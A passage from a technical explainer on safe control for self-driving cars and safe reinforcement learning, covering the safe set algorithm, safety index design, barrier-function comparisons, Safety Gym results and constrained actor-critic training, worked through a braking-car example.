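| Distance per collision, new town | 0.44 km | 4.53 km | 11.7 km |
| Distance per lane departure, training town | 0.30 km | 6.92 km | 17.7 km |
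| Distance per lane departure, new town | 0.29 km | 3.77 km | 5.9 km |

Recovery data accounted for most of the improvement at the intersection and the roundabout. The safety controller helped most in the longer drives, where it more than doubled the distance between collisions. These averages are based on few collisions. At an average speed of 20 km/h, the drives in one town would cover about 83 km, which means roughly nine collisions in the training town with the safety controller and 21 without it.

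A car that hits something every nine kilometres is not safe, although the paper describes the safety controller as guaranteeing safety. The index is based on the distance to other vehicles, so it does not cover some of the collisions, such as one with a fence at a small roundabout. The index does not cover lanes either, yet the car left its lane less often with the safety controller, perhaps because the controller prevented near-collisions that would have led to lane departures, or perhaps partly by chance. The simulator supplied the exact positions of all vehicles, which no real sensor can do.

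### The safe set algorithm of 2014

The safety controller is a version of the safe set algorithm, which Liu and Tomizuka introduced in *Control in a Safe Set: Addressing Safety in Human-Robot Interactions*, a 2014 conference paper about robots that work near people. They published a paper on safe freeway driving in 2016. *Designing Robot Behavior in Human-Robot Interactions* (Liu, 2017) uses the algorithm as the short-term planner of an automated driving system. The work's driving cases include a stationary obstacle, a slow vehicle ahead and a vehicle that cuts in at speed.

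The general index consists of the original safety index and its time derivatives:

φ = φ0 + k₁φ0′ + k₂φ0″ + … + kₙφ0⁽ⁿ⁾

The number of added derivatives, n, is one less than the relative degree, so n = 1 for the braking car. If the controls instead determined how fast the acceleration changes, the index would also need φ0″.

The weights must be chosen so that all roots of 1 + k₁x + k₂x² + … + kₙxⁿ = 0 are real and negative. For n = 1, the only root is −1/k₁, so k₁ must be positive. Holding φ at or below zero then means φ0′ ≤ −φ0/k₁. The closer φ0 gets to zero, the more slowly it can rise, so it never goes above zero.

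With n = 2, positive weights are not enough to keep φ0 at or below zero. For example, k₁ = k₂ = 1 gives complex roots, so if a controller holds φ at exactly zero, φ0 oscillates and overshoots zero. A car that starts 10 m from an obstacle with no closing speed, and with a minimum distance of 5 m, would then get as close as 4.2 m. With k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 1, both roots are −1 and φ0 does not overshoot, provided that φ0 and φ0 + φ0′ also start at or below zero.

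The method also assumes unlimited control. Real brakes make it harder to choose an index, especially one based on squared distance like the 2019 system's. For example, on a straight approach with D = 25 m² and full braking at 3 m/s², α has to be at least 231 to keep the index from rising above zero at speeds up to 8 m/s. At 8 m/s, the index then reaches zero 43 m from the obstacle. For speeds up to 15 m/s, α has to be about 1,500, and the distance at top speed grows to 150 m, compared with 97 m for the braking car's linear index. *Safety Index Synthesis with State-dependent Control Space* (2023) addresses the general problem by computing weights k₁ to kₙ for which a suitable action exists within each state's control limits.

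### A constant rate or a proportional one

Carnegie Mellon University describes the safety index as a nonlinear variant of the high-order control barrier function, a barrier function that also uses derivatives. Wei and Liu compare the safe set algorithm with the barrier method by writing both as a limit on the same quantity:

dφ/dt = (drift) + (control effect) × u ≤ ξ

For the braking car, the drift is v and the control effect is 6. The safe set algorithm sets ξ = −η if φ ≥ 0 and imposes no limit otherwise. The barrier method sets ξ = −λφ in every state, with λ > 0, so a positive index must fall at a rate proportional to its size.

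The table shows the highest acceleration, in m/s², that each rule permits the braking car at 8 m/s, with η = 2 m/s and λ = 1 per second.

| Distance | φ | Safe set algorithm | Barrier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 m | −20 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 65 m | −10 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 60 m | −5 | 1.5 | −0.50 |
| 55 m | 0 | −1.67 | −1.33 |
| 50 m | 5 | −1.67 | −2.17 |
| 40 m | 15 | −1.67 | No permitted action |

The barrier rule starts to limit the car's acceleration when the lorry is 72 m away and makes the car brake from 63 m. The safe set rule does not restrict the car until 55 m, when it must immediately brake at 1.67 m/s². Passengers would probably prefer the barrier rule's gradual braking, but a driver in a hurry would object to slowing down so early. A smaller λ makes the barrier rule intervene even earlier.

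The car at 40 m could stop easily, yet the barrier rule requires more braking than the car can produce. The constant rate is easier to meet when φ is high. It also brings the index to zero within φ/η seconds, or 2.5 seconds from φ = 5, whereas under the barrier rule the index may approach zero without reaching it. The safe set algorithm is stricter at the boundary. *Safety Index Synthesis with State-dependent Control Space* points out that the safety index has to fall there, while a high-order barrier function lets the index stay at zero.

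Wei and Liu also split every command into a part that changes the index and a part that does not. The simplest form of the methods they study corrects only the first part. In the extended version of their paper, they note that a weighted objective can also change the second part. The matrix W in the 2019 system can have this effect.

Their benchmark tested the safe set algorithm, the barrier method and three others. The potential field method pushes the robot away from obstacles, and the sliding mode algorithm adds a correction of fixed strength in the direction that lowers the index. Wei and Liu's own *sublevel safe set algorithm* does not change the robot's command while φ is below zero and uses the proportional rate when φ is above zero. Each method controlled four simulated robots in 40 scenarios of 30 seconds, near a simulated person whose movements came from a model trained on three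 volunteers. The scores below are the highest average number of goals a robot reached without any collision. A dash means the method received no score because of collisions.

| Method | Ball | Unicycle | Two-joint arm | Four-joint arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sublevel safe set | 7.23 | 3.13 | 0.96 | 5.23 |
| Barrier method | 6.07 | 2.73 | 0.37 | 2.53 |
| Safe set algorithm | 5.17 | 2.37 | – | 4.53 |
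| Sliding mode | 5.37 | 3.23 | 0.39 | 5.83 |
| Potential field | 2.50 | – | 0.03 | 4.10 |

The barrier method did better than the safe set algorithm on three of the four robots, and the combined method beat both on all four. The sliding mode algorithm, which is cruder, had the highest score on two robots, which surprised Wei and Liu. None of the robots was a car. The closest was the unicycle, which has a speed and a heading, and all the methods that avoided collisions had fairly similar scores on it. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence for any one rule in driving, but the case for a gradual response above zero seems reasonable.

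### Objections to correcting commands one at a time

L₁, L₂ and S are only as accurate as the vehicle model behind them. If the road is wet but the model assumes it is dry, the quadratic program can return a command that does not lower the index as required. Zhao et al.'s *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm* argues that reinforcement learning usually has no explicit model of the dynamics, and its method queries a simulator instead.

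Another objection is that the safety controller optimises only the current command. If the lorry is directly ahead, L₂ is zero, because a slight turn in either direction barely changes the closing speed. The controller therefore just brakes, even if the next lane is free. The car gets past the lorry only if the planner finds a way round. Liu presents this weakness of short-term planning as a problem of local optima, where every small change looks worse even though a better route exists. Her system runs a long-term planner in parallel with the safe set algorithm.

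Chen and colleagues defend their safety controller mainly on the grounds that it works with any planner. A developer can retrain or replace the network without redesigning the controller. The controller uses only the present positions and velocities of other vehicles, so it does not have to predict where they will go. This is a practical advantage, but it does not make the planner and controller work well together. A planner that does not account for the corrections may propose the same unsafe command at every step, and the car may end up in situations that were absent from the planner's training. Training a policy under the control safe set condition is one way to avoid these problems.

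### Looking further ahead on a slip road

A car joining a busy motorway cannot brake every time another vehicle is close, because its lane is about to end. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses a filter that checks several steps ahead. Its reinforcement learning policy chooses between moving left, moving right, accelerating, slowing down and carrying on as before.

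Before the car acts, the filter simulates the chosen manoeuvre with model predictive control, a method that uses a vehicle model to plan commands over a short horizon. It compares the car's predicted positions with those of the surrounding vehicles. If it predicts a collision, it replaces the manoeuvre with a safe one. Such a filter is often called a *shield*. It has no safety index that would have to decrease at each step, so it can allow a manoeuvre that briefly brings the car closer to another vehicle.

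The policy must also keep its expected accumulated cost below a limit that depends on how much risk the user accepts and on traffic density. With a risk level of 45 per cent and a traffic density of 0.57, on a scale from 0.5 to 1, the limit is about 0.06. A more cautious user or denser traffic generally lowers the limit.

In simulations at several traffic densities, Li and colleagues report significantly fewer safety violations without a loss of traffic efficiency. Violations also fell during training, when the shield was already replacing unsafe manoeuvres. A car learning on real roads would need this protection, which the 2019 approach does not provide because it corrects only the finished planner. But the shield depends on accurate predictions of what other drivers will do, and in dense traffic those drivers may speed up or make room in response to the merging car.

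## Correcting a learner's actions with only a simulator

The 2019 driving system's safety controller relies on equations of motion, which a program that learns in a simulator usually does not have. But the program can give the simulator a state and an action and observe the next state. Engineers call a function they can query but not inspect a *black box*.

*Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and Liu, 2021) uses such queries to keep a learning robot's actions in the control safe set. Its *implicit safe set algorithm* works with any learning method and corrects actions from the first step of training, so the robot does not have to crash to learn. Before training, the designer chooses a safety index from a few known limits, such as top speed and maximum braking. During training, the algorithm tests each proposed action in the simulator. If the action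 violates the control safe set condition, the algorithm searches for a nearby action that satisfies it. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues extended the method to robots that act at fixed intervals.

### Choosing the index from the car's limits

The index has this form:

φ(s) = σ + d_minⁿ − dⁿ − kḋ

Here ḋ is the rate of change of the distance d, and it is negative while the gap shrinks. The designer has to choose the margin σ, the exponent n and the weight k. Setting n = 1 gives the braking car's index, because ḋ = −v when the car drives straight at a stopped lorry.

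The robot may also turn, so let θ be the angle between its direction of motion and the line to the obstacle, and let ω be the rate at which θ changes. If v and a are the speed and acceleration relative to the obstacle, then:

ḋ = −v cos θ

d̈ = −a cos θ + vω sin θ

The continuous-time rule sets η = 0, so the index only has to stop rising once it reaches zero. Its rate of change is −ndⁿ⁻¹ḋ − kd̈. If the robot is moving away from the obstacle, it can keep its speed and direction, and the index will not rise. If it is getting closer, dividing by kv cos θ shows that the index does not rise as long as:

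−a/v + ω tan θ ≥ ndⁿ⁻¹/k

The left-hand side shows how much braking and turning help. In the worst case, the robot is heading straight for the obstacle, so that tan θ = 0 and turning does not help. It is also moving at top speed, which makes −a/v as small as possible under full braking. For n above 1, the right-hand side grows with distance, so the hardest state is the farthest one in which the index is still at or above zero. In that state, dⁿ = σ + d_minⁿ + kv_max. Substituting these values gives the design rule:

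n(σ + d_minⁿ + kv_max)^((n−1)/n) / k ≤ −a_min/v_max

For the braking car, a_min is −3 m/s² and v_max is 15 m/s, so the right-hand side is 0.2. With n = 1, the rule reduces to 1/k ≤ 0.2, or k ≥ 5. The bound of 5 is the number of seconds the car needs to brake from top speed to a standstill.

With n = 2 and σ = 2, the rule becomes 2√(27 + 15k)/k ≤ 0.2, so the weight k has to be at least 1,502. The 2019 system's squared-distance index would need about the same weight for this car. The weight is so large because at long range each metre the car covers changes d² by a lot, about 300 at a distance of 150 m, and the speed term has to offset this.

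### The rule for fixed time steps

The derivation assumes that the robot can change its action at any instant. Zhao and colleagues simulated a robot that could choose a speed and a turning rate only every 0.01 seconds. In one version, the algorithm checked each command's effect over only 0.00001 seconds, which approximates the continuous-time rule. The index did not fall steadily, and it rose to a large positive value between steps 50 and 60. When the algorithm checked the full 0.01 seconds, the index fell steadily until it was below zero.

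For a time step of T seconds, the extended method fixes n at 1 and uses this rule:

(η₀/T + v_max)/k ≤ min{−a_min, a_max}

As before, the margin σ must also exceed the most that the robot's distance to the obstacle can shrink in one step. The required decrease is η = η₀|cos θ|, which equals η₀ when the robot moves straight towards the obstacle.

The journal version of the paper (Zhao, Li and Liu, 2025) includes the division by k, and the proof depends on it. Without the division, the rule would compare a speed with an acceleration, and the braking car could not satisfy the rule for any k.

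With T = 0.1 and η₀ = 0.2, the numerator is 2 + 15 = 17 m/s. The car can brake at 3 m/s² but accelerate at only 1.5 m/s², so the rule requires 17/k ≤ 1.5, or k ≥ 11.3. This is almost twice the 6 that already works for this car. The table shows the distance each value of k requires.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop 5 m away | n = 1, k = 5 | n = 2, k = 1,502 | n = 1, k = 11.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
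| 1 m/s | 5.2 m | 12 m | 39 m | 18 m |
| 8 m/s | 15.7 m | 47 m | 110 m | 98 m |
| 15 m/s | 42.5 m | 82 m | 150 m | 177 m |

The acceleration limit matters because the proof requires the index to fall by η in every state, even when the robot is moving away from the obstacle. Braking then raises the index, so the robot has to accelerate to lower it faster. But moving away already increases the distance, so the acceleration has to provide only the η₀/T part. Using separate limits for braking and acceleration would be enough for this step of the proof. Braking would require k ≥ 17/3 ≈ 5.67, and acceleration would require k ≥ 2/1.5 ≈ 1.33. A designer who knows both limits can therefore use a much less cautious index than the published rule gives.

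The rule also needs a time step short enough that the robot can't turn far during it. The braking car's 0.1-second step would be short enough if θ changes by less than about 4.7 radians per second.

Because η depends on cos θ, the required decrease is zero when the obstacle is exactly to the robot's side. A robot with a positive index could then circle the obstacle forever without recovering. Zhao and colleagues add a *convergence trigger* to prevent this. When cos θ is close to zero and the index is positive, the trigger picks a different permitted action. This action substantially changes the robot's speed if it is moving at less than half its top speed, and turns the robot otherwise. The braking car never needs the trigger because it always faces the lorry.

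### Searching for the nearest permitted action

A valid index guarantees that a permitted action exists, but the algorithm still has to find one. The 2019 system's quadratic program needs equations that are linear in the control, whereas a simulator shows only whether a particular action is permitted. If the proposed action is not, the nearest permitted one must lie on the boundary of the control safe set, so the algorithm looks for points on that boundary:

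1. It draws several random directions in the space of actions, starting from the proposed action.
2. Along each direction, it tests actions at increasing distances, doubling the step each time, until it finds a permitted action or leaves the available range.
3. If it has found a permitted action, it repeatedly halves the interval between that action and the last forbidden one until the two are almost equal, and keeps the permitted one.
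4. It executes the result that is closest to the original proposal.

Suppose the braking car is 54 m from the lorry at 8 m/s, with k = 6, and the learner proposes accelerating at 0.5 m/s². The control safe set, which the algorithm is not given, runs from −3.0 to −1.65 m/s². The algorithm can search only up or down, and its first step is 0.2. The upward search tests 0.7 and 1.1 and then leaves the available range. The downward search tests 0.3, −0.1, −0.9 and −2.5, which is permitted. Halving the interval from −0.9 to −2.5 five times places the boundary between −1.65 and −1.70, and the car brakes at 1.70 m/s². The correction takes 12 simulated steps, including the test of the original proposal.

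Doubling the step can also miss the control safe set. With a first step of 0.25, the downward search would test 0.25, −0.25 and −1.25 before reaching −3.25, which is outside the available range. The algorithm then tests a grid of actions across the range and makes the grid finer until it finds a permitted action. If that action is −3.0, the algorithm searches the line from the proposed action towards it, starting with a quarter of the distance between them. It tests −0.375 and −2.125, then repeatedly halves the interval between them to find the boundary. If this search finds no permitted action, the algorithm works back from the grid point.

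Zhao and colleagues prove that the fallback always finds an action in a finite number of tests if the control safe set is not empty. The proof relies on the set containing at least a small cube, so that a fine enough grid has a point inside it. The stopping-distance index does not meet this requirement for the braking car, because when the index is zero, full braking is the only permitted action. A grid would include full braking only if it had a point at the exact end of the range.

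The result also depends on how many directions the algorithm tries. In one task with four hazards, the learner's return with three directions was 74 per cent of its return with ten, and with five it was 83 per cent. Trying more than ten directions brought no further improvement.

For a simple robot with two controls, each correction searched ten directions and took 0.076 seconds. A four-legged robot with 12 controls needed 20 directions and 0.46 seconds. The simulator used about 98 per cent of the computing time for the simple robot. A car that chooses an action every 0.1 seconds would have little time to spare, although a computer can search all the directions in parallel.

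### Results in Safety Gym

Zhao and colleagues tested the algorithm in Safety Gym, a 2019 benchmark by Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei for learning methods that must avoid danger while exploring. A simulated robot has to reach a goal or push a box to one. When it succeeds, a new goal appears elsewhere. Each environment contains either *hazards*, circles on the ground that the robot can enter but is penalized for entering, or *pillars*, which are solid obstacles. The physics simulator MuJoCo computes the motion, so the learner has no equations for it.

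The main experiment used eight environments with one or four obstacles and a simple robot that could move and turn. The learner was PPO, and the algorithm corrected its actions before the robot carried them out. For comparison, Zhao and colleagues trained PPO without a safeguard, PPO-Lagrangian, and *constrained policy optimisation* (CPO), which limits the expected cost at each policy update. They set the cost limit to zero for both constrained methods. They also tested a *safety layer* that corrects actions using a linear approximation of the cost, learned from recorded data. Each method ran with five random seeds.

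The safeguarded learner had no violations in any environment during training. The table gives the other results at the end of training, scaled so that PPO without a safeguard always scores 1. The size is the minimum distance d_min.

| Environment | Return with safeguard | Return of PPO-Lagrangian | Cost of PPO-Lagrangian | Cost of CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 1 hazard, size 0.05 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 1.59 | 1.05 |
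| Goal, 4 hazards, size 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Goal, 1 hazard, size 0.15 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Goal, 4 hazards, size 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Goal, 1 pillar, size 0.15 | 1.06 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Goal, 4 pillars, size 0.15 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Push, 1 hazard, size 0.15 | 0.84 | 1.12 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Push, 4 hazards, size 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.33 |

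Zhao and colleagues report returns that are 95% ± 9% of those of PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and the safety layer. The 9% is the standard deviation across these comparisons, so it mainly reflects how the safeguard's effect on returns varies by task. The safeguard barely reduced returns when the robot only had to reach a goal past one obstacle. It reduced them more when the robot had to push a box around hazards, possibly because the robot had less freedom to get behind the box.

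With a single small hazard, PPO-Lagrangian had a higher final cost than plain PPO. The robot rarely enters such a hazard, so a method that learns from violations has few examples. The safety layer did badly because its linear approximation was inaccurate for this robot and because it worked directly with the benchmark's cost, which depends only on distance. In the unsafe state that Zhao and colleagues examined, a distance-only index left no safe action for even a perfect search to find.

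On the four-legged robot, the safeguarded learner again had no violations and earned the highest return. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO did worse than plain PPO on this robot, so the safeguard may be most useful when the movement itself is hard to learn.

Zhao and colleagues also ran 20 trials in which robots started in unsafe states. With the safeguard and the convergence trigger, the cost fell to zero within 100 steps, while it fluctuated under plain PPO.

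These are excellent results, but the conditions favoured the algorithm. The same simulator tested each action and carried it out, so the predictions were exact. The obstacles also did not include other drivers.

### Three assumptions that traffic breaks

Zhao and colleagues say their assumptions are easy to meet in practice. This seems fair for a robot among a few fixed obstacles, but much less so for a car in traffic.

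The method assumes deterministic motion, meaning that the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. In traffic, the next state also depends on what other drivers do. A simulator can include these drivers, but their simulated actions are only guesses. Zhao and colleagues expect an extension to random motion to be easy and leave it for later work.

Other drivers also affect the design rule, because it uses acceleration relative to the obstacle. If the vehicle ahead brakes at 3 m/s², full braking by the car behind no longer reduces the closing speed. The effective a_min is then zero, so no value of k satisfies the rule. The designer would need an index based on both vehicles' stopping distances.

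The proof also assumes that at most one obstacle is critical at any time. The design rule guarantees a permitted action for each obstacle separately, but these actions may conflict, as they can in the 2019 system. With fixed time steps, an obstacle counts as critical if its index could reach zero within one step. For the braking car with k = 6, the index can change by up to 2.4 in a step. At 15 m/s, the assumption therefore allows only one stationary obstacle within 99 m straight ahead. This would rule out a row of parked cars on most city streets.

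The method also treats the robot and every obstacle as a circle, with the same minimum distance in all directions, which adds to the difficulty. A distance of 5 m between the centres of two cars is reasonable in a queue but would make it impossible to pass a car in the next lane. The algorithm had no violations with four obstacles, which suggests that it can handle more than the proof covers, although the obstacles in Safety Gym are small and do not move.

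Finally, the algorithm needs a simulator that it can reset, because after each test it restores the earlier state and tries the next action. This is easy in training but impossible on the road, so a real car would need a *digital twin*, a simulator that continually copies the current state of the car and its surroundings and runs faster than real time.

The simulator would not have to be perfect. Suppose the real brakes are 10 per cent weaker than the simulated ones, and the braking car reaches φ = 0 at top speed. The search would choose braking of about 2.5 m/s², but the car would brake at 2.2 m/s², and the index would rise to 0.15. On the next step, the algorithm would start from this higher value and choose stronger braking. The index would settle at about 0.16, well within the 2 m margin. Larger errors are more serious because the required braking could exceed what the car can produce.

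### Learning the motion from recorded data

When no simulator is available, the algorithm can instead learn a model from recorded transitions, each a state, an action and the next state. *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* (Zhao, He and Liu, 2023) uses a *Gaussian process* for this model, a statistical method that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction it makes. The uncertainty is small near recorded data and grows farther from it.

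The safeguard uses this estimate to calculate an upper bound on the next value of the index:

U(s, u) = φ(predicted s') + Lβe(s, u)

Here e(s, u) is the estimated uncertainty. The factor β is large enough that the true next state lies within βe(s, u) of the prediction with a chosen probability of at least 1 − δ. The constant L is the most the index can change for each unit of error in the state. An action is permitted if:

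U(s, u) < max{φ(s) − η, 0}

Uncertainty therefore makes the safeguard more conservative. For the braking car with k = 6, an error of one metre per second in the predicted speed changes the index by 6, so L = 6. If βe(s, u) is 0.05, the bound rises by 0.3. Full braking at top speed lowers the index by 0.315, so the car would have to brake almost fully to keep the bound below zero.

The designer collects the data before training, starting with a grid of states. For each state, the procedure tries actions until one increases ḋ by more than half the amount achievable in the least favourable state, then records the transition. The Gaussian process learns from all the recorded transitions. If the grid is too coarse for the error bounds, the procedure repeats with a finer one.

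Once the grid is fine enough, the same data determine the weight k, with n = 1 and σ = 0. The procedure computes a ratio for each recorded transition. The numerator is the required decrease plus the distance lost during the step, and the denominator is the increase in ḋ minus an allowance for model error and gaps in the grid. k must exceed both 1 and the largest of these ratios.

For the braking car at top speed under full braking, the numerator is 0.2 + 1.485 = 1.685 and the increase in ḋ is 0.3. With a perfect model, k would have to exceed 5.62, as in the exact calculation for this car. If the allowance takes up a third of the increase, the required k rises to 8.4, and the car has to start braking much earlier.

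The theorem guarantees only a single step: if φ(s) ≤ 0, the next value is also at or below zero with probability 1 − δ. If the errors at different steps were independent, δ = 0.01 would leave only a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without a violation. The error theory behind the theorem is more favourable because it provides bounds that hold for all states at once. With such a bound, there is a 1 per cent risk that the model's error exceeds the bound in some state, and the whole drive is safe if it never does.

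The procedure also assumes that some action can increase ḋ in every state, which again excludes a stationary car that cannot reverse.

Zhao and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated two-joint arm near a wall. The state consisted of two angles and two angular speeds, and the grid needed 2,516 recorded transitions. The procedure chose k = 2.54, and with it they found a permitted action in every state they sampled. An arbitrary k of 0.1 left many states without one. In two runs of 2,000 steps, the true index stayed below its upper bound.

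The grid is the main obstacle to using this method for driving. Halving the grid spacing for the arm would multiply the number of transitions by about 16. The MetaDrive state has 49 numbers, and even a grid with only two values for each would have more than 500 trillion combinations. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the grid is impractical for systems with many dimensions.

In Safety Gym, they therefore replaced the Gaussian process with a neural-network approximation, so the error bounds no longer hold. The safeguarded learner still had about 1 per cent as many violations as plain PPO and earned a comparable return. For a complex robot, then, the proof does not cover the version without a simulator, which allows a few violations during training.

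## Training a policy under the control safe set condition

The systems described so far correct an action after a planner or a learner has proposed it. They therefore need equations of motion, a simulator or a learned model for as long as the car is driving. A policy that proposes permitted actions by itself would need none of these on the road. Ma and colleagues train such a policy with the *safe set actor-critic*, the algorithm of their 2021 paper on zero-violation learning. The control safe set condition becomes part of the learning problem:

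maximise J(π) subject to φ(s') − max{φ(s) − η, 0} ≤ 0 in every state considered

Let g(s, u) be the left-hand side of this constraint. An action is outside the control safe set when g is above zero. For the braking car at 54 m and 8 m/s, with k = 6 and η = 0.2, the next index is 1.8 + 0.605u and the limit is 0.8, so g = 1.0 + 0.605u. At 60 m and the same speed, g = −4.2 + 0.605u.

Constrained training optimises return over the whole drive, whereas a filter optimises only the present command. The policy can therefore learn to change lanes well before it reaches a stopped lorry, because this earns more reward and still satisfies the condition at every step. Ma and colleagues see this as an important advantage over filters.

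### A multiplier for each state

Position and speed vary continuously, so there are infinitely many states, each with its own constraint. Averaging these into one constraint would be simpler, but it can hide violations. If the car in the braking example keeps its speed (u = 0) at both 54 m and 60 m, the values of g are 1.0 and −4.2, which average −1.6. This satisfies the averaged constraint, even though the car should be braking at 54 m.

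The alternative is a Lagrange multiplier for each state. Suppose the car's only other aim is a smooth ride, so that it minimises u². At 54 m, the problem is:

minimise u² subject to 1.0 + 0.605u ≤ 0

The Lagrangian u² + λ(1.0 + 0.605u) has its minimum at u = −0.3025λ. With λ = 0, the car does not brake and g is 1.0, so training raises λ. The car then brakes harder until g reaches zero at u ≈ −1.65 and λ ≈ 5.46. The multiplier measures how quickly u² falls as the constraint loosens, so letting the index end the step 0.1 higher would reduce u² by about 0.5. At 60 m, u = 0 already satisfies the constraint, so λ stays at 0.

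No single multiplier suits both states. At λ = 5.46, the car at 60 m would also brake at 1.65 m/s², unnecessarily. At half that value, it would brake at about 0.8 m/s² in both states, which is too much at 60 m and too little in the other state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2026) describes the same pattern in practice, with policies that are too cautious in safe regions and still unsafe in dangerous ones.

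Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, introduced the *multiplier network* to solve this problem. The network takes a state as input and outputs its multiplier λ(s). It can be trained on sampled states, because the sum over all states in the Lagrangian can be replaced by an average over samples:

L(π, λ) = E[ −V(s) + λ(s) × (constraint value in s) ]

Each constraint value is multiplied by its own λ(s) before averaging, so the average does not hide violations. A state that makes up one sample in a thousand has the same ideal multiplier as a common one, although the network will take longer to learn the rare state's multiplier. States that never occur in the samples are unconstrained.

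Feasible Actor-Critic limits the expected accumulated cost from each state, not the change in a safety index. Ma and colleagues tested it on two Safety Gym tasks that allowed at most 10 per cent of a robot's actions to be dangerous. In the task with a car-like robot, PPO-Lagrangian averaged 9.8 per cent dangerous actions, within the limit, but 47 of its 100 test episodes exceeded 10 per cent, compared with 8 for Feasible Actor-Critic. In the other task, 3 Feasible Actor-Critic episodes exceeded the limit, compared with 52 to 73 for the three methods that constrained the average.

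Part of this improvement comes from general caution. On average, only about 6 per cent of Feasible Actor-Critic's actions were dangerous, well below the limit, and its return with the car-like robot was 7.5, against 11.0 for PPO-Lagrangian. The distribution of costs is better evidence for the argument about averages. When TRPO-Lagrangian, another average-based method, met its constraint on average, about half of the sampled states still exceeded the threshold.

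One of the paper's theorems is that, given some strong convexity assumptions, the best return under separate limits is at least as high as under an average limit, but this cannot be true in general. The preceding theorem shows that if every starting state can be made safe, any policy that satisfies all the separate limits also satisfies the average one, so the best return under the average limit must be equal or higher. Stricter safety can reduce reward, as it did in both Safety Gym tasks.

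### Reading the multipliers

A trained multiplier network also shows in which states the constraint is hard to satisfy. By the usual optimality conditions, the multiplier is zero where the policy satisfies the constraint strictly, and it can be positive where the constraint holds with equality. If no policy can satisfy the constraint in some state, the constraint value there stays positive and training raises the multiplier indefinitely.

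A designer has to choose a threshold above which the multiplier counts as infinite. Ma and colleagues used 2 in Safety Gym, based on the relative sizes of the gradients for reward and cost. In one episode, moving blocks surrounded the robot and its multiplier rose above the threshold. The robot turned and waited until the blocks had moved on, and the multiplier fell quickly. The cost critic alone would have been less informative, because a cost over the limit may mean either that no policy could meet the limit from that state or that the current policy is not good enough yet.

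The same reading needs care when the constraint is the control safe set condition. At 10 m and 8 m/s, the braking car is certain to hit the lorry. Under Feasible Actor-Critic with a cost limit below the cost of one collision, the multiplier for this state would grow without limit. Under the control safe set condition, g is again 1.0 + 0.605u, because the condition only requires the index to fall by 0.2. The multiplier is therefore 5.46, the same as at 54 m, where the car can stop easily.

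The multiplier grows without limit here when the control safe set is empty, as it is for a car that is standing 6 m from the lorry and cannot reverse, or for a car at 15 m/s with φ = 0 and k = 4. Neither car is in danger, so a very large multiplier can be a sign of a badly designed index, but a moderate one does not prove that the car can avoid a collision.

### Learning how actions change the index

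Adjusting the policy's actions requires knowing how g depends on u. For the braking car, this follows from the equations of motion. The safe set actor-critic does not have such equations, so it uses a second critic, Qc(s, u), which learns g from recorded driving.

After each step, the program records s, u and s'. It calculates φ(s) and φ(s') from the measured distances and speeds, then uses them to calculate g. Suppose the car in the braking example accelerated at 0.5 m/s² from 54 m and 8 m/s. The index rose from 1 to about 2.1, so g was 1.3, and training moves Qc towards 1.3 for this state and action. Another recorded step, with braking at 2 m/s², gives g = −0.21. From many such examples, the critic learns that g rises by about 0.6 for each extra 1 m/s² of acceleration, and can then estimate g for untried actions in that state.

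Ma and colleagues set the discount factor of the second critic to zero, so its target is just the observed change in the index and training becomes a plain regression. An ordinary cost critic is harder to train because its target, c + γQc(s', u'), includes its own prediction for the next state, so errors in one state spread to others. The second critic's target also does not depend on which policy was driving, so recordings from early in training remain valid.

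The published paper's equation for the cost has a misprint. It gives the cost as φ(s) − max{φ(s) − η, 0}, without the prime on the first φ. This expression equals the smaller of φ(s) and η, so at 54 m it would be 0.2 whether the car braked or accelerated, and a critic trained on it would give the policy no information about actions. The equations before and after the misprint use φ(s'), which is clearly what Ma and colleagues meant.

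One step is enough because a valid index already accounts for long-term danger, so the critic does not have to add up distant consequences. A car that holds 8 m/s at 55.5 m from the lorry gets a g of 0.3 almost seven seconds before it would hit anything, so the learner does not need a collision to find out that this action is forbidden. It also receives a value of g at every step of a safe drive, so the safety signal continues after the crashes stop, unlike the signal from a 0/1 cost.

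The same critic would be useless with a poor safety index, even if its predictions were accurate. If φ were only the original safety index 5 − d, the critic would correctly learn that every action is permitted at 10 m and 8 m/s. More data would not help, because the fault lies in what the critic is trained to predict. *Model-Free Safe Reinforcement Learning through Neural Barrier Certificate* (2023) addresses a case in which the designer does not supply the index. The method learns a safety function alongside the policy and checks its condition over several steps to balance bias against variance in what it learns.

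### The training loop

The safe set actor-critic builds on *soft actor-critic*, a method that gives the policy a bonus for keeping its actions random, so that it continues to explore. The policy outputs a probability distribution over actions and draws one from it. Training repeats these steps:

1. The car drives with actions drawn from the policy, and the program stores each s, u, r and s' together with the value of g.
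2. The program draws a batch of stored steps and updates both critics.
3. At every third update of the critics, it also updates the policy.
4. At every twelfth, it also updates the multiplier network.

The reward critic learns as in other actor-critic methods, with the bonus for randomness added to its target. The critic for the index minimises:

(Qc(s, u) − g(s, u))²

The policy minimises this loss, averaged over stored states and over actions drawn from the current policy:

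τ log π(u | s) − Q(s, u) + λ(s)Qc(s, u)

Here π(u | s) is the probability density of action u, and τ is the weight on randomness. The first term is high when the policy concentrates on a few actions, the second is low for actions with a high predicted return, and the third penalises actions predicted to violate the condition. In states where λ(s) is zero, the policy learns as it would without the constraint.

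The multiplier network is trained to increase λ(s)Qc(s, u), so λ(s) rises in states where the policy's actions have a positive Qc and falls towards zero where Qc is negative. Suppose λ is 3 for the braking car at 54 m and the reward is −u². The policy then settles on braking at 0.91 m/s², for which g is 0.45, so the next update raises λ.

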